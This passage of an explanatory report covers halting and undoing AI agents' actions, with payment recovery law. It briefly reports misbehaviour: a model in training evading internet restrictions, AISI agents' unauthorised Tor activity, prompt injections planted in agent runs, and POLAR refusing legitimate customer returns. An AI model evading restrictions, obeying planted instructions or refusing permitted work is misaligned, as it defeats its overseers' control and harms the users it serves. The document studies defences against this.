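If Control Room breaks down, it denies all requests, whereas Railway's deletion code went ahead when information was missing. Denying everything is disruptive for OpenAI, since one fault can stop all its research jobs. A payment system could reasonably do the same, because most suppliers can wait an hour for their money.

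In the example of 20 payments a second, 35 seconds would cost $350,000. But the 35 seconds start only when somebody decides to stop the job, and deciding can take much longer. In September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI got around its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to look at it three minutes later. The job should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't. Staff were unsure whether it was supposed to, and they ended it by hand two and a half hours later, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*. At the example's rate of $10,000 a second, that delay would cost $90 million.

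In August, OpenAI had set a target for its monitors to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that a likely violation of a critical security boundary is a false alarm, they should pause the activity (Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026)). The full hour would cost $36 million in the same example. OpenAI's research jobs don't pay invoices, so these sums only show how little the last 35 seconds matter when the decision takes an hour. The target is useful because it makes pausing the default when staff are in doubt. In September, staff apparently didn't know whether to err towards pausing or continuing.

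AISI also took much longer to detect the problem than to stop it. It stopped every run within an hour of its alert, but the agents' unauthorised activity had begun three days earlier, on July 25. The alert came from general security monitoring that detected the Tor traffic, because AISI had no monitor watching the exercise as it ran. It is now adding one that can block actions as they happen. OpenAI estimates that its own monitoring of this kind adds 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covers.

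Control Room stops only the model. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, the research process around the model may keep running after the halt, without new model output. Stopping the model may be enough for most research. But if a payment agent has already written a script to pay a list of suppliers, the script no longer needs the model and will keep paying until someone stops it or blocks the bank credential.

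## Rollback, compensation and ratings of reversibility

Stopping an agent does not undo the actions it has already completed. Suppose the manufacturer halts its accounts-payable agent at noon and finds that the agent had changed Northgate's address in the supplier system that morning and paid a deposit on bearings nobody needed. The company has three technical ways to put this right.

The company can restore a saved state by loading last night's backup of the supplier system. This brings back the old address but erases everything else staff entered this morning. The company can instead apply an exact inverse, an action that cancels the agent's change and affects nothing else. Here, that means typing the old address back in. Neither method recovers the deposit, because the money is in Northgate's account. The company needs a compensating action for that, such as cancelling the order and asking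 for a refund. Northgate may keep a fee, and both companies' books will still show the payment and the refund.

*A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, by Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), explains that compensation guarantees only that the records end up consistent. They may differ from what they would have been if the mistake had never happened. In return, compensation aims to leave intact the work of anyone who has used the mistaken data since.

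### The saga

Database engineers worked out a systematic way to compensate in the 1980s. A long database transaction can hold on to records for hours and delay all the short ones. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting a long transaction into a series of short ones that each take effect immediately, and called the series a saga. Each step T has a compensating step C. If every step succeeds, the database runs

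T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

and if the step after Tⱼ fails, it runs the compensating steps in reverse order:

T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁

Other transactions can run between the steps of a saga, so a compensating step can't simply restore the old values. If a saga books an airline seat and later has to cancel it, the compensating step adds one to the number of free seats. Resetting the number to what it was before the booking would ignore any seats that other customers had booked in the meantime.

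Here is a saga for an urgent order at the manufacturer. The last step fails because no lorry is free.

| Step | Compensating step | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reserve €5,000 of the purchasing budget | Release the reservation | Nothing outside the company |
| 2. Order the bearings from Northgate | Cancel the order | A €200 cancellation fee |
| 3. Pay a €2,000 deposit | Ask for the deposit back | Several days without the money |
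| 4. Book a lorry | None, because the booking failed | Nothing |

The software asks for the deposit back, then cancels the order, then releases the budget. The sequence matters because later steps usually depend on earlier ones. If the software cancelled the order first, Northgate might have no open order to refund the deposit against.

### Sagas for agents

In an ordinary saga, a programmer writes the steps and their compensations beforehand. But an agent chooses its steps as it works, so the programmer can't know which ones will need undoing.

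*SagaLLM* (2025), by Chang and Geng, deals with this by planning. A model draws up the whole task in advance, including a compensation for each operation, and separate validation agents check the work. Robust Agent Compensation (RAC) instead waits to see what the agent does. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, describe a program that sits between the agent and its tools:

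1. The program records every tool call in a log, with its inputs, its result and whether it succeeded.
2. If a call fails and the error looks temporary, the program waits and tries again.
3. If that doesn't work, it asks a model for another tool that could do the same job.
4. If that fails too, it works out from the log which actions depended on which, and compensates the latest ones first.
5. For each action, it finds the compensating tool and the values that tool needs. To undo a flight booking, for example, it calls the cancellation tool with the confirmation number from the original booking.
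6. It adds an account of all this to the text the agent reads, and the agent carries on from there.

A tool's developer can declare its compensating tool in the tool's MCP description, and the agent's developer can declare it in the agent's settings. If neither does, RAC uses a model to identify it, as it did in most of the tests.

Perera and colleagues tested RAC on tasks with failures that the instructions didn't mention. All the agents used Gemini 2.5 Flash, an old and inexpensive model.

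| What goes wrong | Plain agent | Agent with instructions on recovery | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A factory machine breaks down for a while | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| A factory machine breaks down for good | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The last of three flight bookings fails, so the agent must cancel the other two | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Three runs per task are too few to rank the methods. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, the plain agent handled the permanent breakdown in all three runs. But none of the four methods, RAC included, managed the flight bookings in any run. The flight task is the closest of the three to a real saga, so these results don't yet support relying on any of the methods to clean up after payments.

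The comparison may also be unfair to SagaLLM, because its published code failed when Perera and colleagues ran it, and they had to repair it after its developers didn't reply. When they removed the limits on time and computing, SagaLLM kept replanning around the permanent breakdown and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations. In a simulation this only wastes computing, but real suppliers charge for cancelled orders.

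A more worrying weakness for payments is that if RAC can't find a compensating tool, it treats the action as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this default because many harmless actions, such as printing a page, can't be undone, and an error at every such step would make the system unusable. But the most serious actions, such as a final payment or an email to a customer, can also lack a compensating tool, and RAC would skip them and compensate the rest. A company could avoid this by requiring someone to mark each tool as harmless, compensable or irreversible before an agent may use it.

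RAC also rolls back everything the agent has done in the task, even if only the last part went wrong.

### Restoring the agent doesn't recall its payment

Many agent frameworks, the software that developers build agents on, save checkpoints, which are copies of what the agent has read and done so far and sometimes of the files on its machine. If the agent crashes or makes a mistake, the framework loads a checkpoint and the agent continues from there. This erases the agent's record of any payment it made after the checkpoint was saved, but it doesn't reverse the payment, because the checkpoint doesn't include the bank's records.

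*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can lead to a second payment. A user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent generates a unique reference number, sends the money and asks a service that Bob controls to confirm receipt. The service returns a garbled reply that crashes the agent, and the framework restores the checkpoint from just before the transfer. The agent sees an unpaid request, generates a new reference number and pays again. The bank would have rejected the old number, but it treats the new one as a separate transfer, so Bob now has $1,000. He can send another garbled reply and collect a third payment.

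In the experiment, an agent running on the model Qwen3-32B paid twice through a simulated bank in all 10 runs with a restored checkpoint and in none of the 10 runs without one. Ordinary programs are less prone to this because they send the same request when they retry, and banks' duplicate checks depend on the requests matching. A model writes its request again each time, and rounding differences in the hardware can change the wording even when the model's randomness is turned off.

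The researchers also found reports, mostly from users, of related problems in 12 agent frameworks and coding tools. None of the 12 guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once.

Restoring a checkpoint can also bring back an approval the agent has already used. Suppose an employee asks an agent to delete one customer's data, and a manager approves it with a single-use token. After the deletion, the employee rewinds the agent to the moment it received the token and tells it to delete a different customer's data. The second deletion succeeded in both attempts when the server checked only the token's signature. When the server kept its own list of used tokens, it refused every attempt.

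#### Keeping the record outside the agent

Zheng and colleagues propose a log of irreversible actions that is kept when an agent is restored to an earlier state. When the restored agent makes a call, a small model compares it with the log. If the agent is requesting the same payment again, it receives the bank's original reply and no money moves. If the amount or recipient has changed, the system blocks the call until someone confirms that it is meant as a new action. The researchers have not built this system, and they acknowledge that the model could make mistakes or be tricked.

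A simpler remedy for invoices is to have software build a reference from the invoice and instalment numbers, because that reference stays the same after a restore.

Framework developers could also fix the checkpoints. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) sets out rules for how an agent should resume, tests five frameworks against them and supplies a repair. It also describes a system called Crab, which gives a restored agent the saved replies to its earlier calls so that it doesn't repeat the calls. Two other recent systems listed in *Safe to Resume?* (2026) restore more of the agent's surroundings. DeltaBox rolls back files and running programs, and AgentRewind saves the agent's context together with its environment. Restoring more of the company's own machine is useful, but it doesn't undo changes at the bank.

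Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) argue in *Revisable by Design* that software can always cut an agent's context back to an earlier moment, but can undo changes to the outside world only as far as the actions themselves allow. If an agent has booked a ticket with a cancellation fee, even a more capable model cannot cancel it without paying the fee. A company can reduce such costs only by changing the tools or the order of the work, for example by adding a cancellation function or leaving irreversible steps until last.

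When a user changes their mind partway through a task, Zhai and colleagues recommend that the agent go back to just before the earliest action that conflicts with the new request. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, this gave results about as good as starting again, which discarded 14.6 times as many completed steps.

### Five classes of reversibility

Before a company lets an agent take an action, it needs to know whether it can undo that action. MCP lets developers tag a tool as read-only or destructive, but the tags don't show whether anyone can reverse the tool's effects or what that would take. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five Reversibility Classes and assigns one to each of 536 tools from 20 MCP servers.

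| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule for the agent | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act freely | 333 |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify someone | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A known further action gives an acceptable result at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance | 18 |
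| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort; this class includes changes to access | Ask every time | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make it good | Never act without explicit permission | 115 |

Exact restoration has three conditions:

- Somebody has recorded the full earlier state.
- The agent already has the authority to write that state back, without anyone else's help.
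- Nobody outside has seen the change, received it or acted on it.

Suppose the manufacturer's agent changes the bank account number recorded for Northgate. The supplier system keeps the old number and the agent may write to that field, so at first the change meets all three conditions. That afternoon, payments go out and a bank acts on the new number. The agent can still put the old number back, but doing so no longer restores the earlier state. The change's class therefore depends on when somebody notices it, and a delay before new details take effect would keep the change restorable for longer.

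The software looks up each call's reversibility class in the list of tools and can adjust it according to the call's arguments. If a tool isn't on the list, the software treats the call as irreversible. A company can move some actions to a more reversible class by saving the earlier state first. If the save fails, the original class applies. A backup can't make a disclosure more reversible, because the recipient has already read the information.

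#### How far to trust the labels

The labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi wrote with help from AI. For the 481 tools where a comparison was possible, they converted the developers' own tags to the same scale and checked them against the labels. The tag and the label differed for 118 tools. The tag gave the higher class for 85 of these and the lower for 33. All 13 tools labelled compensable were among the 118, because MCP has no tag for an action whose effects can be offset at a cost.

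A difference between two labels doesn't show which is wrong. Sufi also reviewed 150 of the tools himself, mostly by approving classes that an AI had suggested. He rated 148 and agreed with the draft on 75, or about half. He gave a higher class to 67 and a lower one to six. The disagreement was greatest for R1, where he kept only one of the 31 draft labels and rated the other 30 tools as harder to undo. Some of these differences came from different assumptions about who might have seen a change or who could perform the recovery. An agent can make R1 changes without asking, so a company should check those labels itself before using them.

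#### The replay of recorded attacks

Waghmare and Sufi then applied their classes to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an old model, to see which actions the system would have held for approval. Attackers had planted instructions in 949 of the runs and succeeded in 47. The researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of those 47.

| Rule | Attack actions held, of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
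|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before every change | 18 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility Classes with a session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| The same, but with web visits treated as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |

The last row shows that catching 11 more attacks, with nine more requests, depended on how the session guard classifies calls that could send information out. Once the agent has read data, the guard treats any such call as irreversible unless the recipient is on an approved list. It counts a visit to a web page as such a call, because the address can carry private data to whoever runs the site. Without that assumption, the classes caught the same number of attacks as asking before every change and saved only four requests.

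So the five grades added almost nothing in this test, while the rule about web visits caught 11 attacks. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that none of the 11 would have been caught without that rule, and that the results don't support the hope that the system would reduce the number of approval requests. The replay shows that the system would have asked someone for approval, but not whether that person would have refused.

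### The restore that erased a colleague's work

Restoring a saved earlier state can do damage. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a text file after saving a copy. In some tests, a colleague then also edited the file before the software tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit.

| What the colleague did | Restore the saved copy | Restore it only if nobody has edited the file since | Merge the versions |
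|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | File restored | File restored | File restored |
| Edited another paragraph | Colleague's work lost | No change; a person must decide | Agent's edit removed, colleague's kept |
| Edited the same line | Colleague's work lost | No change; a person must decide | No change; a person must decide |

Each result was the same for all four versions of the file. Restoring the saved copy fully met the usual standard, because the file matched its original state byte for byte. A test that checked only for this match would have passed even though the colleague's paragraph was lost.

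The same thing happened in a database, where an agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the software undid the agent's action by deleting the table. This returned the database to its original state, but the new row was lost.

For a single value, a conditional update avoids the problem. Suppose the manufacturer's agent changes Northgate's phone number from 100 to 200, and a clerk later corrects it to 300. The undo instruction should read "set the number to 100 if it is still 200". Because the number is now 300, the clerk's correction stays in place. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, updates of this kind restored the old value when nobody else had changed it and preserved later changes. The tests ran one change at a time, so they don't cover two people writing at the same instant.

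Some undo commands also restored less than their labels indicated. Most programmers use Git to keep versions of their code. Its standard method for undoing a saved version normally restored everything the researchers measured, but if the agent had saved while merging two versions, the undo lost the record that a merge was under way. One database tool made each change permanent before replying to the agent, so the database's own rollback command came too late to undo it.

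### Scoring the way back

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) works out how an agent's action could be undone and refuses the action if it can't be undone well enough. It uses a table, written by hand for each type of business, that records how each tool's effects can be undone. When the agent proposes a change, the software searches the table for a sequence of undo steps and scores each one.

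| What the table records | Score of the undo step |
|---|---|
| Another tool reverses the action exactly | w |
| The action can be undone while some condition holds | w if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool makes up for the action at a loss | w × (1 − loss) |
| The action uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| The action has an outside effect, such as sending an email | 0 |

Here w is a number up to 1 that expresses how confident the table's author is in the entry. The loss is a number from 0 to just under 1, standing for a cost such as a cancellation fee. The score of the whole sequence is the score of its weakest step:

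score = minimum of the step scores

Suppose the manufacturer's agent wants to change a delivery address and move the lorry to another day. It could undo the first change by restoring the old address, which scores 0.95. It could undo the second by rebooking the original day for a fee. With a confidence of 0.90 and a loss of 0.20, that step scores 0.90 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.72. The lower of the two scores is below POLAR's threshold of 0.80, so the software refuses the call.

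An average would have given 0.835 and let the call through. Using the minimum prevents an easy step from offsetting a difficult one, and a single step that nobody can undo brings the whole score to zero. However, the minimum doesn't add up small losses. Twenty undo steps that each score 0.81 pass just as one does, although the company would pay twenty fees. POLAR does calculate a total loss, but uses it only to choose between sequences that have already passed.

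#### Results by type of business

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. They used six models in each setting, which gave 18 combinations, and attempted 150 runs per method for each combination. The mean task reward, which measures how well the agent did its job on a scale from 0 to 1, rose in eight of the 18 combinations.

Four of the eight were at the airline, where the four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18. The two strongest models did worse there with POLAR than without it. At the shop, the reward fell for five of the six models. The largest drop was from 0.455 to 0.213, for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The shop's customers often want to return or exchange something, and POLAR's table lists both as outside effects with a score of zero, so POLAR refused requests that were probably legitimate.

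The gains at the airline may not come from the scoring either. One variant of POLAR counted only exact inverses. The airline has none, so this variant refused nearly every change the agent proposed. It raised the reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same tests. A weak agent makes so many wrong changes that blocking nearly all its changes may help as much as choosing carefully which ones to block. Current agents are much stronger than the ones in this test, and if the pattern holds, a strict veto would hurt them more often than it helped.

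As Kang and colleagues point out, the reward also doesn't measure prevented harm. Nobody checked which of the 1,745 refused calls would have done damage. POLAR also doesn't test the undo steps it finds. If the table's author has forgotten to record that a tool sends an email, the software may approve a call that nobody can undo.

When an action gets a low score, it is better to ask the customer for confirmation than to refuse the action. POLAR has a mode that asks for confirmation, but the surviving records were too incomplete for the researchers to report how well it worked.

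### When undoing fails or isn't enough

Researchers have paid far less attention to undoing agents' actions than to helping agents remember things. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks. Only 27 had any rollback mechanism, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. Some of the 27 correct only the agent's own memory. Others compensate for a half-finished task or try to reverse an effect outside the agent, and Ding and colleagues consider this last kind the rarest. None of the 27 reported how often recovery succeeded, how much was lost or what it cost. The survey covers research, so commercial products may do better, but a company choosing one has little published evidence to guide its choice.

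A compensation can itself fail. Northgate may refuse to return the deposit, whether or not the manufacturer has a legal right to it. If a compensation fails under RAC, the software reports the error to the user and leaves the task partly reversed. Somebody then has to find out which steps went through. A refund request can also time out and be sent twice, so it needs a fixed reference number, as a payment does.

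Undo tools also give an agent new ways to cause harm. An agent that can cancel orders to correct its own mistakes can also be tricked by a forged email into cancelling good ones. The assistant that took another customer's place at the Melbourne gym did so with an ordinary cancellation. A safer design gives the cancellation tool to the recovery program and lets it cancel only orders that, according to the log, the agent placed in the same task.

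A reversible action can still do harm, which is why Waghmare and Sufi don't offer their classes as a substitute for judging severity. PocketOS got all its data back, but its founder described 30 hours of disruption. Similarly, if the manufacturer's agent put every supplier on hold on the morning of a payment run, nobody would get paid that day, even though a clerk could reverse each change exactly and none would need approval under the suggested rule for R1.

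## Which payments can be recalled, and who bears the loss

An agent's software can request that a payment be returned, but it can't force anyone to return it. Whether the money comes back depends on the law and the payment network's rules. An agent may use the same tool to make a card payment, which the card issuer can reverse weeks later, and a stablecoin transfer, which perhaps nobody can reverse.

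The table compares five ways to pay in the United States. ACH, the Automated Clearing House, carries batches of payments such as wages and supplier bills. A wire is a single transfer from bank to bank, usually completed the same day. Instant payments run at any hour on two networks, FedNow and RTP.

| Payment | Who may reverse it | Grounds | Time limit | Must the recipient agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
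| Consumer credit card | The card issuer, after the cardholder disputes the charge | Unauthorised use; goods not accepted or not delivered as agreed | 60 days after the statement for billing errors; the cap on liability for unauthorised use does not depend on this deadline | No, but the merchant can contest it |
| ACH payment to a supplier | The sender or its bank | Duplicate, wrong account, wrong amount, or paid later than intended | The reversal must reach the recipient's bank within five banking days of settlement | No, but the recipient must receive notice |
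| Wire | The sender, usually with the banks' agreement | Any, before the bank accepts the order; once the recipient's bank has accepted, only an unauthorised order, a duplicate, a wrong recipient or an overpayment | An automatic right only before acceptance | The recipient's bank must normally agree |
| Instant payment | Nobody by right; the sender's bank may ask for the money back | Any, since it is only a request | Final within seconds | In practice, yes |
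| Stablecoin transfer | Nobody by right; some issuers can freeze coins | For a freeze, usually a request from a court or the police | Final once the blockchain confirms it | Yes, unless the authorities step in |

The ACH entries come from *Reversals and Enforcement* by Nacha, which writes the network's rules. The wire entries come from the New York State Senate's *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order* (2025), the state's text of Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), which every state has adopted in nearly the same form.

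An ACH reversal can correct only the listed mistakes. If an agent orders the wrong bearings but pays the correct price to the correct account, the company has no grounds for a reversal. If the company sends one anyway, the recipient's bank can return it within two banking days for a business account, or within about 60 days of settlement if a consumer complains. Nacha treats wilful or reckless misuse as egregious if it involves at least 500 entries, or several entries that total $500,000, and the fine can reach $500,000 per occurrence. An agent that used reversals to undo any kind of mistake could reach 500 entries quickly.

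### $20,000 to an outdated account

Suppose the manufacturer's US subsidiary owes Northgate $20,000, and its agent pays an account that Northgate gave up last year when it sold a division. The account now belongs to the division's new owner, to whom the manufacturer owes nothing. Northgate still expects its money. If the manufacturer pays again, it will have paid $40,000 for a $20,000 bill and will need to recover the first payment.

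If the company paid **by ACH**, it can reverse the payment because the money went to an account other than the intended one, which Nacha's *Reversals* (2021) lists as a permitted reason. If the payment settled on a Monday, the reversal must reach the other bank by the following Monday. The new owner doesn't have to consent. But according to Stockman Bank's *Reversals*, the other bank doesn't have to process the reversal if the account is closed or would become overdrawn, so the company may get nothing if the new owner has already spent the money.

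The deadline is a bigger problem, because the manufacturer may not notice the mistake until Northgate chases the invoice a month later. Nacha's *Risk Management Topics* explains a rule that lets the manufacturer's bank then ask the other bank to return the money for any reason. The other bank must answer within ten banking days, but it may refuse. If it does, the manufacturer has to pursue the new owner for the money itself. Asking suppliers to confirm receipt within five banking days would catch more of these errors while the manufacturer can still reverse them.

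**If the manufacturer paid by wire**, it can cancel the order by telling its bank early enough to give the bank a reasonable chance to act before accepting it. Once its bank has accepted the order, the manufacturer needs the bank's agreement or a network rule that allows cancellation. Once the new owner's bank has accepted too, payment to the wrong recipient is a permitted ground for cancelling, but that bank normally still has to agree. Unless the manufacturer and its own bank have arranged otherwise, the manufacturer must cover its bank's losses and expenses from the attempt, including reasonable lawyers' fees, even if the attempt fails.

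The wire named Northgate as the recipient but gave someone else's account number. New York State Senate's *Misdescription of Beneficiary* (2026), another part of Article 4A, lets the recipient's bank rely on the number if it doesn't know about the mismatch. Lexis Legal News (2019) explained that the bank has no duty to check and may rely on the number even if it was negligent in missing the mismatch.

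The loss then falls on either the manufacturer or its own bank. To avoid paying for the wire, the manufacturer must prove that the new owner had no right to the money. Even then, it must pay if its bank proves that it had notified the manufacturer that banks may pay by number alone. A signed notice is enough proof, so a bank that includes one in its account agreement leaves the loss with the manufacturer, who may sue the new owner. Without the notice, the bank bears the loss and may sue the new owner itself.

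**By stablecoin.** The manufacturer bears the loss as soon as the transfer goes through. If the new owner controls the old address, the company can ask for the money back or sue. If nobody still has the key to that address, nobody can send the money back from it. Some issuers can freeze or unwind transfers, but most require a government or law-enforcement request, according to *The payment infrastructure layer*, an analysis by the US law firm FBT Gibbons. A freeze alone doesn't return the money.

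### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

A company can wait years to recover money even when it has a good claim to it. On August 11, 2020, Citibank meant to pass on about $7.8 million in interest to the lenders of Revlon, a cosmetics company. It instead sent them nearly $900 million, enough to repay the whole loan three years early, and most of it was Citibank's own money. Staff had to set three fields in the software to keep the principal from going out, but they set only one, and three people approved the payment.

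Citibank asked for the money back the next day. Some lenders returned it, but others kept about $500 million. In February 2021, a federal court in New York ruled that they could keep it under a doctrine called discharge for value, which lets a creditor keep money it is owed if it received the money without notice of a mistake. An appeals court reversed that ruling in September 2022, because the loan was not yet due and the warning signs should have led the lenders to ask questions.

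The manufacturer has a simpler claim to its $20,000 because it owes the new owner nothing, though even a strong claim for that amount may not be worth a lawsuit. Discharge for value is more likely to matter when an agent pays a real creditor against the company's wishes. For example, if the finance director wanted to hold back payment on an overdue invoice to save cash and the agent paid it, Northgate could probably keep the money.

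### What "authorised" means when an agent exceeds its instructions

Under US payment law, whether a payment was unauthorised usually depends on whether the user gave the agent the means to pay, even when the agent bought something the user didn't ask for.

Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, from the US consumer-finance regulator (CFPB), defines an unauthorised transfer as one that is started by someone without actual authority and does not benefit the consumer. The official commentary gives the example of a consumer who lets a relative or co-worker make transfers. If that person exceeds the authority they were given, the consumer is fully liable until she tells the bank that the person may no longer make transfers. Telling only the AI agent, or the company that runs it, would not be enough.

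Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, so an AI agent is not one. This probably doesn't help the consumer, because a bank can argue that she gave the company behind the agent access to her account, or that she made the transfer herself using software. FBT Gibbons gives the example of an agent that buys the wrong replacement filter at double the price, and concludes that the regulation may treat the payment as authorised, but no regulator has settled the question.

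A transfer is unauthorised if a thief makes it with the consumer's stolen card details. It is harder to decide whether a transfer is unauthorised when the thief uses prompt injection to make the consumer's agent send the money, because the consumer chose to trust that agent.

Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, protects payers somewhat more. CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. The limit also applies to business cards, although an organisation with ten or more cards from one issuer can agree to different terms. But a cardholder who lets somebody use the card is again liable if that person exceeds their authority. A better option for her is to dispute the charge for goods that she did not accept or that the merchant did not deliver as agreed. According to a law-firm alert published by Mondaq, the merchant then bears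 the loss in practice, and buyers who simply dislike the agent's choice have a reason to describe it as a delivery problem.

Companies have less protection because Regulation E does not cover business accounts, so Article 4A governs the manufacturer's wires and its ACH payments to suppliers. Under the New York State Senate's *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* (2026), a payment order binds a company that authorised it or is responsible for it under agency law. An unauthorised order can also bind the company if the bank acted in good faith and followed a commercially reasonable security procedure that both had agreed on. An agent with the company's bank login will normally pass that procedure.

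Under the same section, the bank can rely on the security procedure only if it also obeyed any written restriction the customer placed on its payments. Suppose the manufacturer instructs its bank in writing to accept only payments of up to $25,000 to listed accounts. If the bank lets through $90,000 to an unlisted account, it can't use the security procedure to make the manufacturer pay. The company has no such defence if the limit exists only in the agent's software. The bank can ignore an instruction that contradicts its written agreement with the customer or arrives too late to act on.

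Fraud doesn't necessarily make a payment unauthorised either. If a forged email leads the manufacturer's agent to pay a thief posing as Northgate, Nacha's rules would class the payment as authorised under "false pretenses". The thief's bank may return a payment it finds suspicious, normally by the second banking day after settlement, but it doesn't have to. If the real Northgate sends poor bearings, the manufacturer has to settle the matter with Northgate directly.

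### What Visa and Mastercard require

Visa added rules for agent payments to its public rulebook in April 2026. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates the framework to April 18. According to the alert on Mondaq, the company that offers the agent must register with Visa, verify the user's instructions, enforce limits that match them and keep records. FBT Gibbons explains that the payment must use a token that Visa's system issues for the purpose.

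These rules help prove what the user asked for, but they don't shift the loss away from the user. *When the first agent purchase gets disputed*, a newsletter from TinyFish, which sells agent software, quotes wording that makes the cardholder responsible for the agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". TinyFish also found no dispute category for agent purchases in either network's public guides. Visa requires the order confirmation to stay on file for 120 days, but the confirmation doesn't record why the agent chose the purchase.

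Mastercard's public transaction rules did not mention agents when FBT Gibbons reviewed them. Mastercard handles agents through products such as Agent Pay, which uses its Verifiable Intent records. A disputed Mastercard purchase by an agent therefore falls under general rules written for human buyers. Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* reports that no special liability shift exists yet for agent payments. The card issuer generally carries the risk of fraud when the agent has authenticated properly, but that risk doesn't include an agent's honest mistakes.

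The alert on Mondaq describes a hard case in which an agent books a flight that meets every instruction, but the passenger has only an hour to clear customs, recheck bags and make the connection. The bank did what the agent asked, and the airline sold a valid ticket. The passenger could argue that a usable connection was an obvious condition of the request, and the agent's provider could answer that nobody had stated it. The payment statutes don't resolve that dispute, so a court would have to examine the contract, the conversation and the records. Asking the user to approve the terms of every purchase would prevent many such disputes but would also remove much of the reason to use an agent.

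### The EU and the UK

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it, and a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The bank's record that somebody used the payer's card or login does not necessarily prove consent. UK law has similar rules. These rules give consumers a better starting point than Regulation E does, but the directive, which dates from 2015, does not settle whether a broad instruction to an agent counts as consent to each purchase. Businesses can agree to give up some of these protections, including the rule on proof.

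Better authentication may weaken the consumer's case in a payment dispute. Visa reports that passkeys secured all the payments in its European agent programme and linked each one to a verified user and an explicit instruction. That makes it harder for a thief to pay, but it also gives the bank evidence that the user consented.

For the outdated account, EU law resembles the US rule on wires, because a bank that follows the account number has carried out the payment correctly. It must still make reasonable efforts to recover the money. Since October 2025, euro-area banks have also had to compare the payee's name with the account number before sending a transfer in euros, and warn the payer if the two don't match. A bank that fails to make this check may have to refund a payment that goes to the wrong account as a result. The manufacturer's agent would have received this warning, but the company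 would bear the loss if the agent ignored it. Businesses may opt out of the check when they submit payments in batches, as many do to pay suppliers.

In the UK, banks have had to reimburse victims of many bank-transfer scams since October 2024, up to £85,000 a claim. The scheme covers consumers, very small businesses and small charities, so it would exclude all but the smallest manufacturers. It covers only fraud, not money that a customer or an agent sends to the wrong account by mistake.

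### Why the electronic-agent law gives little help

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted. It has rules for "electronic agents", meaning programs that act without a person reviewing each step. Section 14 allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing. An order is therefore not void just because an AI agent placed it.

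Section 10 lets an individual, but not a company, cancel some mistaken orders. If a shopper types 10 instead of 1 on an automated website that gives her no chance to correct the error, she can cancel the order if she promptly notifies the seller, follows reasonable instructions for returning the goods and has not benefited from them. But the section covers an error that the individual makes while dealing with someone else's program. If her own agent orders ten pairs of shoes instead of one, the error is the agent's, and on the ordinary reading she has no right to cancel under this section.

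Section 10 also covers parties who agreed on a procedure to detect errors in their messages. If only one party followed the procedure, that party can avoid the effect of an error that the other would have detected by following it. Two companies whose agents trade with each other could therefore agree that every order needs confirmation of quantity and price. Otherwise, the outcome depends on the contract and the general law of mistake. UETA does not change Article 4A, so it can affect the manufacturer's contract with Northgate but not the finality of the wire.

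### Cover for agents' mistakes

American Express announced in April 2026 that it would protect cardholders from charges caused by the errors of registered AI agents. Kiplinger later described American Express as the only credit card provider that offers such protection. However, in the preliminary terms in *The next generation of commerce*, American Express promises the cover "in the future", so cardholders should check that it has started before relying on it.

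Under those terms, the cover applies to US credit cards issued by American Express. The agent must be registered and must have sent the company the purchase instructions that the cardholder approved. A purchase counts as an error if it departs from those instructions. The cardholder must first try to return the goods where possible. American Express would then cover the full charge and other reasonable costs that the error caused directly. It may reject a claim if the instruction was subjective, such as a request for the "best" product.

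If the shopping agent had bought size 8 shoes instead of size 10, the cover would probably apply. It probably would not apply to the $145 pair that the agent chose because of the shop's false claim, since that pair met every stated condition. It probably would not apply to the flight with the one-hour connection either, unless the passenger had specified a minimum connection time.

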